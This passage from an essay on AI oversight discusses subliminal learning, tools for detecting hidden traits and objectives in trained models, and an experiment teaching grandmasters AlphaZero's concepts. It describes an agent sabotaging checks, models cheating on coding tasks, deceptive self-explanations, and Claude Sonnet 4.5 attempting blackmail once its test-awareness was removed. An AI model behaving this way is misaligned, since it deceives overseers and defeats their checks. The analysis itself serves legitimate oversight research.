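Cloud and colleagues had other language models examine the numbers. They also put large sets of examples directly into a model's input and asked about the trait. Neither method identified the trait, even with hundreds or thousands of examples, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026).

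Hadley and Gultepe compared the original model's average activations on 512 number sequences from a biased teacher and 512 from an unbiased one, and found no sign of the animal. They also calculated gradients, which show how training on the numbers would push the activations. When they had created the teacher's bias by steering, the gradients pointed slightly towards the animal, but only someone who already had a list of candidate directions could have noticed. The gradients showed no sign of the animal when the bias came from an instruction.

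Simple statistics can sometimes show that a biased teacher's numbers are different. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often biased teachers began a sequence with each number, then made artificial sequences with the same frequencies but no other pattern. In small Pythia models, the artificial sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo models. An auditor with numbers from an unbiased model for comparison might notice the shift in frequencies, but could not tell from it that the teacher's bias was toward elephants.

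The original model can help her interpret it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the instruction that makes the numbers most probable. If s* is the teacher's instruction and s is a guess, the average loss on the data is

L(s) = constant + average of KL(p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s))

Here p(· | x, s) gives the probabilities of the model's possible answers to prompt x under instruction s. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero only if they are identical. So with unlimited data, no guess can do better than the teacher's own instruction.

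There are too many possible instructions to try them all, so Hu and colleagues use a shortcut called SALVE. They replace the instruction with 128 vectors and adjust them to maximize the probability that the original model assigns to the numbers. They then ask the model to repeat its instructions and build up the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the numbers. On data from a cat-loving teacher, one result described an assistant "with a profound love for cats".

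SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. GPT-5.4-mini, which saw examples of the data and repeatedly revised its guesses according to their scores, named it in none. One of its guesses was a "strict numeric puzzle solver". The preference is therefore present in the data, but extracting it requires the right network. The preference is a clear example of an imperceptible feature, since an overseer who learns that the numbers encode a preference for cats still can't recognise it in them. SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's bias came from steering.

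### Why shared weights matter

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a student did not acquire the teacher's preference when the two were built on different models. A toy model with two weights, p and q, shows why. Its tendency to answer "cat" is 3p + q, its tendency to write the number 87 is p + 2q, and both weights start at 0. If training the teacher to like cats moves its weights to (0.2, 0.1), its tendency to answer "cat" rises to 0.7 and, as a side effect, its tendency to write 87 rises to 0.4.

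The student trains only to match the numbers. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so the weights move in the direction (1, 2) until they reach (0.08, 0.16):

tendency to write 87 = 0.08 + 2 × 0.16 = 0.40

tendency to answer "cat" = 3 × 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.40

The student now tends to answer "cat" even though its training never mentioned animals. In another model, the tendency to write 87 might be −p + 2q. The same training would move that model's weights to (−0.08, 0.16), and its tendency to answer "cat" would fall to −0.08. In a real network, the multipliers depend on all the other weights, so two networks have similar multipliers only if their weights are similar.

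Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result for a teacher that is a slightly altered copy of the student. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the table of multipliers that links small changes in the weights to changes in the outputs. If training minimises the squared difference between the outputs, a small step moves the student's weights by a multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

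Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Training on the teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, therefore can't move the student away from the teacher. This does not guarantee that any particular trait will transfer.

Tang and colleagues have since found that transfer can occur without shared weights, though it is far weaker. They used variants of Pythia-160M that differed in their random initial weights, the order of their original training text, or both. The table shows how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every comparison student, and the typical increase in those runs.

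| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Hadley and Gultepe argue that the link between animals and numbers is an accident of the weights rather than a meaningful association, such as cats having nine lives. To test this, they added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy network as both teacher and student. Noise should have weakened a meaningful link, but transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. They tried only one version of this test, but an accidental link would explain why people and unrelated models find nothing in the numbers.

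These arguments about changed weights don't directly cover a teacher that differs from the student only in its instructions. Blank and colleagues propose that the instruction acts much like a constant vector added to the teacher's activations, and that training changes the student's weights so that they add a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activations but kept the instruction, the teacher's numbers no longer transmitted the preference. If the student learns to add a constant vector, an auditor can look for it in the student's activations without examining the numbers.

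### Comparing a model before and after training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, do this with a method they call the Activation Difference Lens. It needs the model from before and after the training in question, but not the training data:

1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 pieces of ordinary text that have nothing to do with the training.
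2. At the middle layer, subtract the original model's activation from the trained model's at each token.
3. Average the differences over all the texts, separately for each of the five positions.
4. Turn the averages into words. One way is the logit lens. Another, Patchscope, inserts the average into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated words, and records which words the model produces next.
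5. Steer the trained model by adding the average to its activations while it answers everyday requests.

Averaging removes differences that depend on the text. Suppose the billing agent learned to interfere with checks during its latest round of training. On three unrelated passages, the differences between its activations before and after that training might be

(0.5, 0.0, −0.2, 0.3), (0.0, 0.4, −0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, −0.3, 0.2)

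Their average is (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2), which is 0.4 times d, the direction for interference with a check. This works even if none of the three passages mentions a check. In step 5, an auditor would exaggerate the trace by adding a multiple of the average, and the agent might then write about rigged tests when asked for a recipe.

To measure how useful this is, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an investigator built on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 models had learned. Twenty models had trained on documents containing false facts, six on harmful advice, six on a game in which they hide a secret word, and one on numbers from a cat-loving teacher. Another language model, which had the correct answers, graded the investigator's reports from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the report had the broad topic right, and grades of 4 or 5 required specific details. For comparison,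 other investigators had only chats with the models and the models' ordinary answers to the requests used in step 5.

| Investigator | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The advantage over chat is large, but a grade of 2 is a low standard. An auditor who learns that a model's training was about baking still doesn't know which false claims about baking the model will make. The chat investigators also did very well on the secret-word models, whose responses openly state that they are playing a game.

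### Tests on subliminal learning

The investigator given activation differences identified the number-trained model's love of cats without prompting it. The words from Patchscope included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when the researchers steered the model while it wrote a joke about a barista, the output included "cozy cat coffee". The result is impressive because none of these words appear in the model's training data, but it covers only one model and one animal.

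Hadley and Gultepe had mixed results with Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the differences between the student and original models over the positions where the models read numbers, then applied a version of the logit lens. When the teacher's bias came from steering, the top words for a student of a cat-loving teacher were all forms of "cat". When the bias came from an instruction, most of the top words had no clear connection to the animal, even though the students had acquired the preference. Minder and colleagues used a different model, different token positions and the more sensitive Patchscope, any of which could explain their success. So an auditor who can't read anything in the average difference should not conclude that the model has no hidden preference.

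Amjith and colleagues made the broadest test, on 30 students that had learned one of three animals or three colours from numbers. They examined the weights directly. Their students trained with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For each candidate word w, their "weight lens" calculates

s(w) = sum over m of ‖τ_w · ΔW_m‖²

The vector τ_w is the direction that represents the word in the original model, and ΔW_m is the correction to weight matrix m. The score measures how strongly the corrections can push activations along the word's direction.

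The lens ranked the right word first out of 12,688 English words for 24 of the 30 students, and in the top ten for all of them. The wrong words it ranked first were close, such as "kitten" for the cat students and "turquoise" for one student that had learned teal. It also distinguished students with a trait from students trained on an unbiased model's numbers almost perfectly. When Amjith and colleagues instead scored the words by average activation difference, the right word was never in the top ten, because general words such as "awesome" came first. After they subtracted the scores of students with other traits, the right word was in the top ten for 26 of the 30.

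An auditor using activation differences may therefore need several similarly trained models for comparison. The weight lens doesn't need them, but Amjith and colleagues tested it mainly on one model and on traits that a word or short phrase can name. A tendency to sabotage certain kinds of work would be harder to list as a candidate.

### Putting the difference into English

An NLA does not need such a list. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave NLA verbalisers the difference between a trained model's activation and the original model's.

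Verbalisers train only on whole activations, so the researchers first checked whether verbalisers could also describe sums and differences of activations. They combined activations to form word analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which should give "queen". Across four models, 80% to 87% of the descriptions included the expected word when the researchers took the activations at the words themselves. The subtracted word almost never appeared.

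They then tested models that had learned to hide a secret word, 20 for each of the four original models. The descriptions named the secret for most of these models, often at tokens before the user's message, so an auditor could find the word without asking about it or letting the model write anything. The NLAs were built for the original models, so their own weights couldn't have contained the secrets, a possibility that complicated Anthropic's audit of the hidden objective. Chance better explains a few of the successes, since the verbalisers mentioned "book" and "song" for almost every model, whatever its secret was.

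The method did less well on three models trained on harmful advice. On the scale from 1 to 5, investigators with NLA descriptions averaged 2.67, compared with 3.55 for Minder and colleagues' method, 3.18 for activation oracles and 1.80 for chat. Many descriptions began with the format of a text, such as a blog article, and mentioned the subject only in passing, so the investigator often mistook the format for the main finding. After further training on differences, one NLA's success rate at naming secret words absent from its training rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, but a second NLA's rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

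Blasi Núñez and colleagues did not test subliminal learning, so we don't yet know whether an NLA can describe a preference learned from numbers. A model that hides the word "moon" has trained on conversations about it, which probably leaves a more obvious trace than training on numbers does.

### Whether the traces depend on narrow training

The models in these experiments trained on thousands of examples with a single theme. A company's assistant trains on many subjects, so its average activation difference might contain no readable trace of any of them. Minder and colleagues raise this objection to their own results and provide much of the evidence for it.

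They suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time, even when the text is about something else. To test this, they replaced the part of the trained model's activations along the average difference with the corresponding part of the original model's activations. The trained model then did worse on its training data. On unrelated text, two of the three models did better, as expected if the trace were a harmful by-product. The third did slightly worse, but almost any such replacement made it worse.

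Diluting the training data also weakened the trace. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten false-fact documents reduced it substantially, and with equal amounts of each, no investigator averaged a grade above 2. In two of the three models, dilution weakened belief in the false facts comparatively little, so an auditor could miss something a model had learned quite well. The kind of broad training that turns a language model into an assistant left little or no readable trace.

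The method can work even when the narrow training is not the only difference between the models. Minder and colleagues also compared the final model with a version from before its much broader training as an assistant, and the investigator did about as well as when only the narrow training differed. This could help a company that adapts an existing assistant using a single dataset written by another model, which is where subliminal learning seems most likely.

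Dilution may be less of a problem for SALVE. When Hu and colleagues mixed a biased teacher's numbers with unrelated ones, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same proportion of biased numbers at which students began to acquire the preference. But they added only numbers, and a company's training data would also contain ordinary text.

The conditions for subliminal learning may be narrow too. Blank and colleagues found it only with LoRA and similar training, and not when all the weights could change. Tang and colleagues found it when all the weights could change, but in a model with only 160 million weights. If the effect is weak in ordinary training, overseers have less reason to worry about it, and the 30 students that Amjith and colleagues trained with LoRA are a poor guide to how well the weight lens would work in ordinary training.

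## Teaching chess grandmasters to recognise AlphaZero's concepts

Even after a tool has named the preference hidden in a list of numbers, an overseer cannot recognise it in the next list. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), from Oxford and Google DeepMind, tried to teach people to recognise an AI system's concepts for themselves in chess. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes how they extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, and used example positions to teach these concepts to four of the world's best players. If the teaching worked, the players could recognise the concepts at the board without AlphaZero's help.

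AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and a search program uses these estimates to explore how the game could continue. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in the network's activations, although the network was trained without human games. Schut and colleagues later looked for concepts that human players did not have.

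### Finding a concept in better and worse lines of play

A line is a sequence of moves by both players. For any position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line and many worse ones. If the preferred line follows a plan, some property should be stronger along it than along the others. Schut and colleagues assume that this property is a direction in the space of activations, and search for a vector v that makes

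|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

as small as possible, on the condition that

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the network's activation after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ is its activation after t moves of a worse one. Minimising the sum keeps most entries of v at zero. An all-zero vector would meet the condition as written, so a worked example needs a minimum gap between the two sides, say 1. Suppose the lines are two moves long and each activation has four entries.

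| Step | Preferred line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.0, −0.2, 0.1) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5) | (0.0, 0.5, 0.1, −0.3) |

The solution is v = (2, 2, 0, 0), which gives a gap of exactly 1 at both steps. The third and fourth entries also differ between the lines, but in opposite directions at the two steps, so v gives them zero weight.

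Each vector has thousands of entries, so many different vectors would fit a single pair of lines. Schut and colleagues therefore compared the preferred line with several worse ones that branch off at different moves. They skipped pairs that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them might be arbitrary. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

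The researchers took their starting positions from AlphaZero's games, choosing those where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker. A concept that explains their disagreement is probably one AlphaZero learned late in training.

### Filtering the concepts and choosing examples

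Many of the resulting vectors applied to only one position or matched ideas that people already had, so the researchers filtered them. They first tested whether another network could learn each concept from examples. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. The researchers trained it to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

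Students that trained on a concept's positions improved much faster on that concept than the comparison students did. They also improved more on random positions, so some of what they learned was general chess skill. The same might be true of human students.

The second filter tested whether a concept was new to people. Schut and colleagues calculated the main directions along which activations vary, separately for AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games. They then rebuilt each concept vector as closely as they could from each set of directions. The novelty score is the squared error with the human directions minus the squared error with AlphaZero's. For example, if the main human direction is (1, 0, 0, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), the vector (2, 2, 0, 0) has a squared error of 4 with the first and almost 0 with the second, so its novelty score is about 4. The researchers kept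 a concept only if its score was positive however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts.

A positive score means that a vector fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but people may already know the idea. Grandmasters may avoid a plan they know because it is too risky against a human opponent. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective, and that a new concept may combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar situations.

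To find teaching examples, they ran AlphaZero's search on more positions and kept those where, at every step, the preferred line scored at least as high on v as a worse line. In one such position, AlphaZero retreats its queen and slowly regroups its pieces on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage. Most players would instead continue the attack on the black king by capturing with a rook.

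### The grandmasters' scores

The four players were current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each set, and the researchers never told them which puzzles belonged together. The experiment had three phases:

1. The player tried to find the best continuation in each puzzle.
2. The player studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
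3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The players had a fixed amount of time to learn the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. At each stage, the players also summarised their thinking in their own words.

| Player | Before studying | After studying | Change in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
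| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The published article gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, which does not match the counts. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. On average, they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept.

Schut and colleagues call this gain statistically significant and report a standard error of 0.12, which measures how far chance might shift the average. That figure looks too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error can't be much below 0.32. Even at that value, the gain would be unlikely to be due to chance alone. But a simpler calculation gives weaker evidence. If scores on the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5% of the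 time.

### Whether the players learned the concepts

The experiment had no control group, so even if chance were ruled out, the cause of the gain would be unclear. After studying AlphaZero's answers, any strong player would know that the best move in these puzzles is often a quiet, odd-looking one rather than a natural one. Knowing this could raise a player's score in the third phase even if they had learned nothing about a particular concept. The first player's rise from none to five fits this explanation as well as it fits learning the concepts. With only four puzzles per concept, a few easier ones in the second set could also have made a large difference, although the researchers divided the puzzles between the sets at random.

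Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because so few players took part. They note that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that players may have overthought some of them. They also accept that studying the answers may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, but reply that top players do this routinely and so have less to gain from priming. This reply is only partly convincing. Playing as they normally do, the players had found AlphaZero's move in just a quarter of the puzzles, so a general change of approach could still have helped them considerably.

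The researchers wanted to test as many concepts as possible, so they gave each player different ones, and no concept was tested on more than one player. A controlled study could use fewer concepts and more players. Half the players would study examples of concept A and the other half equally difficult examples of concept B, for the same length of time, and then everyone would try new puzzles of both kinds. If the first group solved 50% of the A puzzles and 30% of the B puzzles, while the second group did the reverse, the players would have learned something specific to each concept. If both groups solved 40% of each, general practice would explain the results. A second test months later would show whether the ability lasts.

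*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a large controlled experiment with a much simpler skill. The researchers paid 1,155 people to collect points by moving through networks of linked nodes. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach links worth 400 points each, but people tend to avoid losses. A learning program found the strategy within minutes. The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players, and placed three copies of the program in the first generation of 15 populations. From the second generation on, players chose someone from the previous generation to learn from, knowing only the candidates' average scores.

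In the populations without programs, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 populations that began with programs, people kept using it in every later generation, although the programs played only in the first. This is strong evidence that people can learn a strategy from a machine and keep using it after the machine is gone. But we can infer little from it about whether people can learn AlphaZero's concepts, because "take losses early" is a short rule, and people learned it by watching complete solutions.

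### Recognising a concept without a name for it

The chess experiment is meant to change the observer lastingly, whereas the other tools for looking inside networks help an overseer only while she uses them. A player who has learned the concept notices something on an ordinary board that she would have missed before. By the standard used so far to sort tools, the training turns the concept from an imperceptible feature into a recognisable one.

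A player may also be unable to say what she has noticed. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, where a black pawn attacks it from h6, and then retreats it to e3. The detour weakens the black king by drawing the pawn forward, though it seems to waste a move. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas the same exchange would lose with the pawn on h7. Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn near White's own king. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the training and two of four afterwards.

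Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. That description could fit thousands of chess positions, and they acknowledge that the common element of the examples is not obvious. Perhaps the concept has no short description, or perhaps the vector combines several unrelated ideas and there is no single concept to learn. The description doesn't show which is true, so the evidence has to come from performance on new examples. The missing control group is therefore a more serious problem here than it would be for a clearly defined concept.

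Brinkmann and colleagues also asked players to write down how they approached the task. In the populations that had begun with programs, about 30% to 50% of people in each generation mentioned accepting losses. Some of the rest may have used the strategy without describing it, but others had presumably not learned it.

An overseer could train in a similar way on the direction that scores high on fifty passages with nothing obvious in common. She would study passages where the direction is strong and others where it is weak, then sort new ones and check her answers against the network's activations. If she did well, she could recognise the feature in transcripts from systems whose activations she cannot access. However, she might have learned a slightly different rule that also fits the examples, and she would need more practice whenever further training of the network changed what the direction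 represents.

### Attempts beyond chess

No one seems to have published such an experiment with a language model. The closest designs use networks that process images. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants saw five images that strongly activated a feature from a sparse autoencoder, worked out what the feature responded to, and marked where it would be active in ten more images. The task took 25 minutes on average, even though it covered only two features, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a similar task in which people receive three visual hints about a feature, but not its name, and point to where it is strongest in an image. Both tasks test recognition more directly than the chess puzzles did, because a grandmaster could also find AlphaZero's move by calculation. However, participants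 in the first study could already recognise branches and water.

A language model could also do the teaching. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model should explain itself over a long conversation, keeping track of what the user already understands and offering help without being asked. Been Kim, the lead author, also worked on the chess study. One of their hypothetical examples is a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, invent a name for a concept she lacks, and set her increasingly difficult puzzles.

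To test such teaching, Kim and colleagues suggest asking people to predict how the concept applies to new cases. The learner's score is the share of cases where her prediction matches the model's verdict, for instance on whether to refuse a request. When nobody can obtain the model's verdict, researchers would have to measure whether the learner gets better at a practical task, such as winning chess games.

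The proposal is a position paper and reports no experiment with people. Kim and colleagues expect such experiments to be difficult, because every conversation would go differently and the learner's replies are part of the method. They suggest using language models as stand-ins for learners during development. This would be quick and cheap, but a network's ability to learn a concept is weak evidence that a person can. A network had already learned every concept the grandmasters studied, but the players improved on only eight of 13.

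Models also often cannot explain their own behaviour, which limits what they can teach about it. Kim and colleagues recommend other methods for high-stakes uses such as searching for hidden goals, since a deceptive model might mislead its student. They suggest that researchers could partly guard against deception by changing the model's activations during the conversation and checking whether its explanations match the effects. In the chess study, the researchers used AlphaZero's activations to select the positions the grandmasters saw, so AlphaZero could not influence the selection. A model that chooses its own examples could leave out the cases an overseer most needs to recognise.

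## Where the three categories blur for learned systems

If the grandmasters did learn AlphaZero's concepts, those concepts became perceptible to them without changing. This doesn't happen with the instruments Humphreys had in mind. A chemist who has read spectra for thirty years still can't sense nuclei absorbing radio waves. The table lists the seven cases and the category that fits each one best.

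| Case | What people lacked | What the tool does | Best fit | How researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript analysis and monitors | Time to read everything | Searches and summarises text | Extension | Read flagged passages; hid known answers; planted bugs |
| Pictures and sounds made from activations | A form in which to take in the numbers | Builds an image or a sound | Conversion | Had people predict a network's responses; randomised its weights |
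| Sparse autoencoders | Knowledge of which directions matter | Rewrites an activation as a few labelled features | Conversion | Audited planted objectives; retrained with new random seeds |
| NLA descriptions of unstated suspicion | Access to thoughts missing from the transcript | Describes an activation in English | Conversion or detection | Steered the model; compared tests with real use |
| NLA descriptions of facts a model uses but does not report | A way to get the model to report them | Describes an activation in English | Conversion or detection | Used documents whose writers were known |
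| Traces of hidden training | Any visible sign of the trait in the data | Compares a model before and after training | Detection | Planted preferences; compared models without them |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | The concepts themselves | Selects positions for players to study | Detection, then perhaps a lasting skill | Set new puzzles, without a control group |

The monitors fit well under extension, and the preference hidden in lists of numbers fits under detection. Other cases are harder to place because training produced the networks being observed and often the tools used to observe them.

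### One description can convert and detect

A single NLA description of one activation can fall into two categories for the same overseer. Suppose a description of the billing agent's activation contains two claims: the text is about a failing billing program, and the agent expects nobody to check its edit. The overseer could learn about the failing program from the transcript, so the first claim only converts the activation into a form she can read. If the agent never wrote that it expected no check, the second claim detects something she could not have learned from the transcript.

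Asking whether an overseer could recognise the property doesn't settle which category applies. People easily recognise suspicion of a test when a model writes it down, as Opus 4.6 often did in the blackmail scenario. But in the run where it declined to blackmail Kyle and gave no sign of suspicion, the transcript contained nothing to recognise. The category is therefore conversion for suspicion in general, but detection for this instance.

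This is a good reason to classify claims rather than tools. Denamganaï's ideal reader provides a test. If someone with unlimited time and skill could not have established the claim from the transcript, the tool detected something. The same tool can support both kinds of claim, just as a camera can photograph a face or, with a long exposure, record a galaxy too faint for anyone to see.

Sorting claims this way takes more work than sorting tools, but the overseer then knows which claims need outside evidence. She can check a claim about the failing program by opening the file, but she needs steering or a second tool to check a claim about what the agent expected.

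### A stronger reader moves the line

In Bazzani and Mossing's experiment, Qwen guessed writers' native languages better from descriptions of its own activations than from their essays, while Opus 4.8 did well from the essays alone. A teacher who has marked thousands of English essays might notice habits that most people would miss. Whether the descriptions reveal something hidden or only save effort therefore seems to depend on who is reading the essays.

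Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the best explanation for a person also depends on the concepts she already has and on what she wants to do. (Mechanistic interpretability is research into how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour.) A developer can accept a rough account if she wants to nudge a model's behaviour, but she needs a more precise one if she has to guarantee that the model is safe.

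Humphreys's later work suggests a reply to the worry that this makes the categories arbitrary. He defines a process as essentially epistemically opaque to an agent X at time t if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know everything relevant about the process (quoted in Ratti 2026, *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*). Imperceptibility can also be defined relative to an agent and a time. Whether a crate is too heavy to lift depends on the lifter, but the description is still useful once we know who has to lift it. In oversight, the relevant reader is the overseer with whatever help she actually has.

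Some classifications will change as models improve. A company that can use Opus 4.8 need not treat the native language of Qwen's users as hidden, but it may have no stronger model to help it audit Opus 4.8. The preference for cats in the number lists may stay hidden even from stronger models. GPT-5.4-mini never identified the animal, while SALVE, which used the original model, usually did. If the link between cats and those numbers is an accident of one network's weights, a more capable model would probably do no better than GPT-5.4-mini without access to that network.

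### Features that depend on the dictionary

Humphreys defined augmentation as access to features that people cannot detect "in their original form". This assumes that a feature has a form before anyone builds an instrument to detect it. The assumption holds for nuclei, which absorb radio waves whether or not anyone measures them. It may not hold for a feature that appears in one sparse autoencoder's dictionary but not in that of another trained on the same activations. Such a feature may exist only as a product of how the first dictionary divides up the activations.

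*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should not expect a single correct way to divide up a network. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and none of these is the one true level. A neuroscientist can treat a firing neuron as a simple component when explaining a brain circuit, and as a mechanism when explaining its ion channels. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it helps people explain, predict and change a network's behaviour, rather than by whether it mirrors the network's "real" structure.

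According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a researcher who uses any sparse autoencoder assumes in advance that features are directions and are rarely active. The TopK and JumpReLU designs add the assumption that a feature is seldom both weak and important. In the billing example, the direction for interfering with a check had a strength of only 0.10 during honest repairs, and the autoencoder set that strength to zero. If a strength of 0.10 were enough to influence the agent, the autoencoder would hide that influence by design.

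Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't conclude that features are inventions. In their view, a trained network contains a real causal process, and a faithful explanation has to match it step by step as well as predict the right outputs. They also adopt three conditions, from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, for saying that activations represent a property. For the direction d in the billing example, they would work like this:

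- **Information:** The score on d tells an observer whether the agent is interfering with a check.
- **Use:** The agent relies on that information, so removing d from its activations impairs what it does with it.
- **Misrepresentation:** The agent can get it wrong. Adding d during an honest repair makes the agent more likely to treat the repair as interference.

None of these conditions refers to a dictionary, so a direction that meets all three reflects something in the network even if another autoencoder would have split it in two. Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's vehicle, here the direction, from its content, here interference with a check. Two dictionaries can identify different vehicles while both give good evidence that the network represents the content, which is what the overseer wants to know.

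This reply works less well for the direction behind the fifty unrelated passages. Nobody can say what property the direction represents, so researchers can't test whether the network has information about that property or can represent it incorrectly. They could still remove the direction and see whether the network's behaviour changes, but the features that best fit the category of detection are the hardest to show to exist outside the dictionary.

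### Instruments built from the system they observe

The part of an NLA that writes descriptions starts as a copy of the model under study. Hacking's argument from agreement relied on microscopes that use different physical processes, but a model and its copy don't differ in this way. Their agreement adds little evidence because the copy may repeat the model's errors.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a tool that works differently. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. Researchers build it once for each layer and then apply it to any activation:

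1. Run the model on 1,000 texts similar to those it first trained on.
2. Calculate how a small change to the activation at one position would change the final layer's activations there and at later positions.
3. Average these effects over all the positions and texts. The result is a matrix J, a table of numbers that links changes at this layer to changes at the last one.
4. To read a new activation h, multiply it by J and apply the model's normal last step, which scores every token.

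In symbols,

scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here W is the model's own table for turning a final activation into token scores, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving J out gives the logit lens.

Averaging over texts distinguishes a direction that generally makes a word more likely from one whose effect depends on the text. Suppose that adding d to an activation raises the score for "cheating" by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 in three texts, while adding another direction changes it by 0.9, −0.8 and 0.2. The averages are 0.6 and 0.1, so the lens associates the word with d and only weakly with the other direction.

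When Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the model with a hidden objective, "reward" and "bias" were often among the top 25 tokens just as the model began to reply, even when a user asked for 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective, and the logit lens did not show them either. The J-lens produces only a list of words, so its output can't include invented details such as a fictional Oxford study, as an NLA's might. Still, it is not wholly independent of the NLA, because it relies on the audited model's own later layers. The researchers also knew which two words to look for.

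Even when the two tools really agree, they might not be detecting an objective. Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that had first trained on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks and had then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. When the model was asked to write an ordinary credit-card number validator, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly". Across 40 coding prompts, such words were already common after training on the documents, before reinforcement learning. The model with the hidden objective had also been trained on documents about biased reward models, so an NLA and a J-lens could both correctly detect the subject of those documents without showing that the model pursued any objective.

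Hacking's microscopes were not completely independent either, since the same person looked at the same specimen through both. A second instrument needs to be unlikely to make the particular mistake the auditor is worried about. The J-lens is a reasonable check if she worries that an NLA's explanation is made up, but she needs evidence from the model's behaviour if her worry is that the model has read about an objective without adopting it.

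Gurnee and colleagues provide such evidence about evaluation awareness. They put another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in versions of the blackmail scenario and removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" from its activations. The share of runs in which it wrote that it suspected a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. Removing so many directions may have disturbed other parts of the model's reasoning, and it still refused in most runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. But the change in behaviour did not depend on a model describing an activation, so it is better evidence than a second English description would be that recognising a test affects what the model does.

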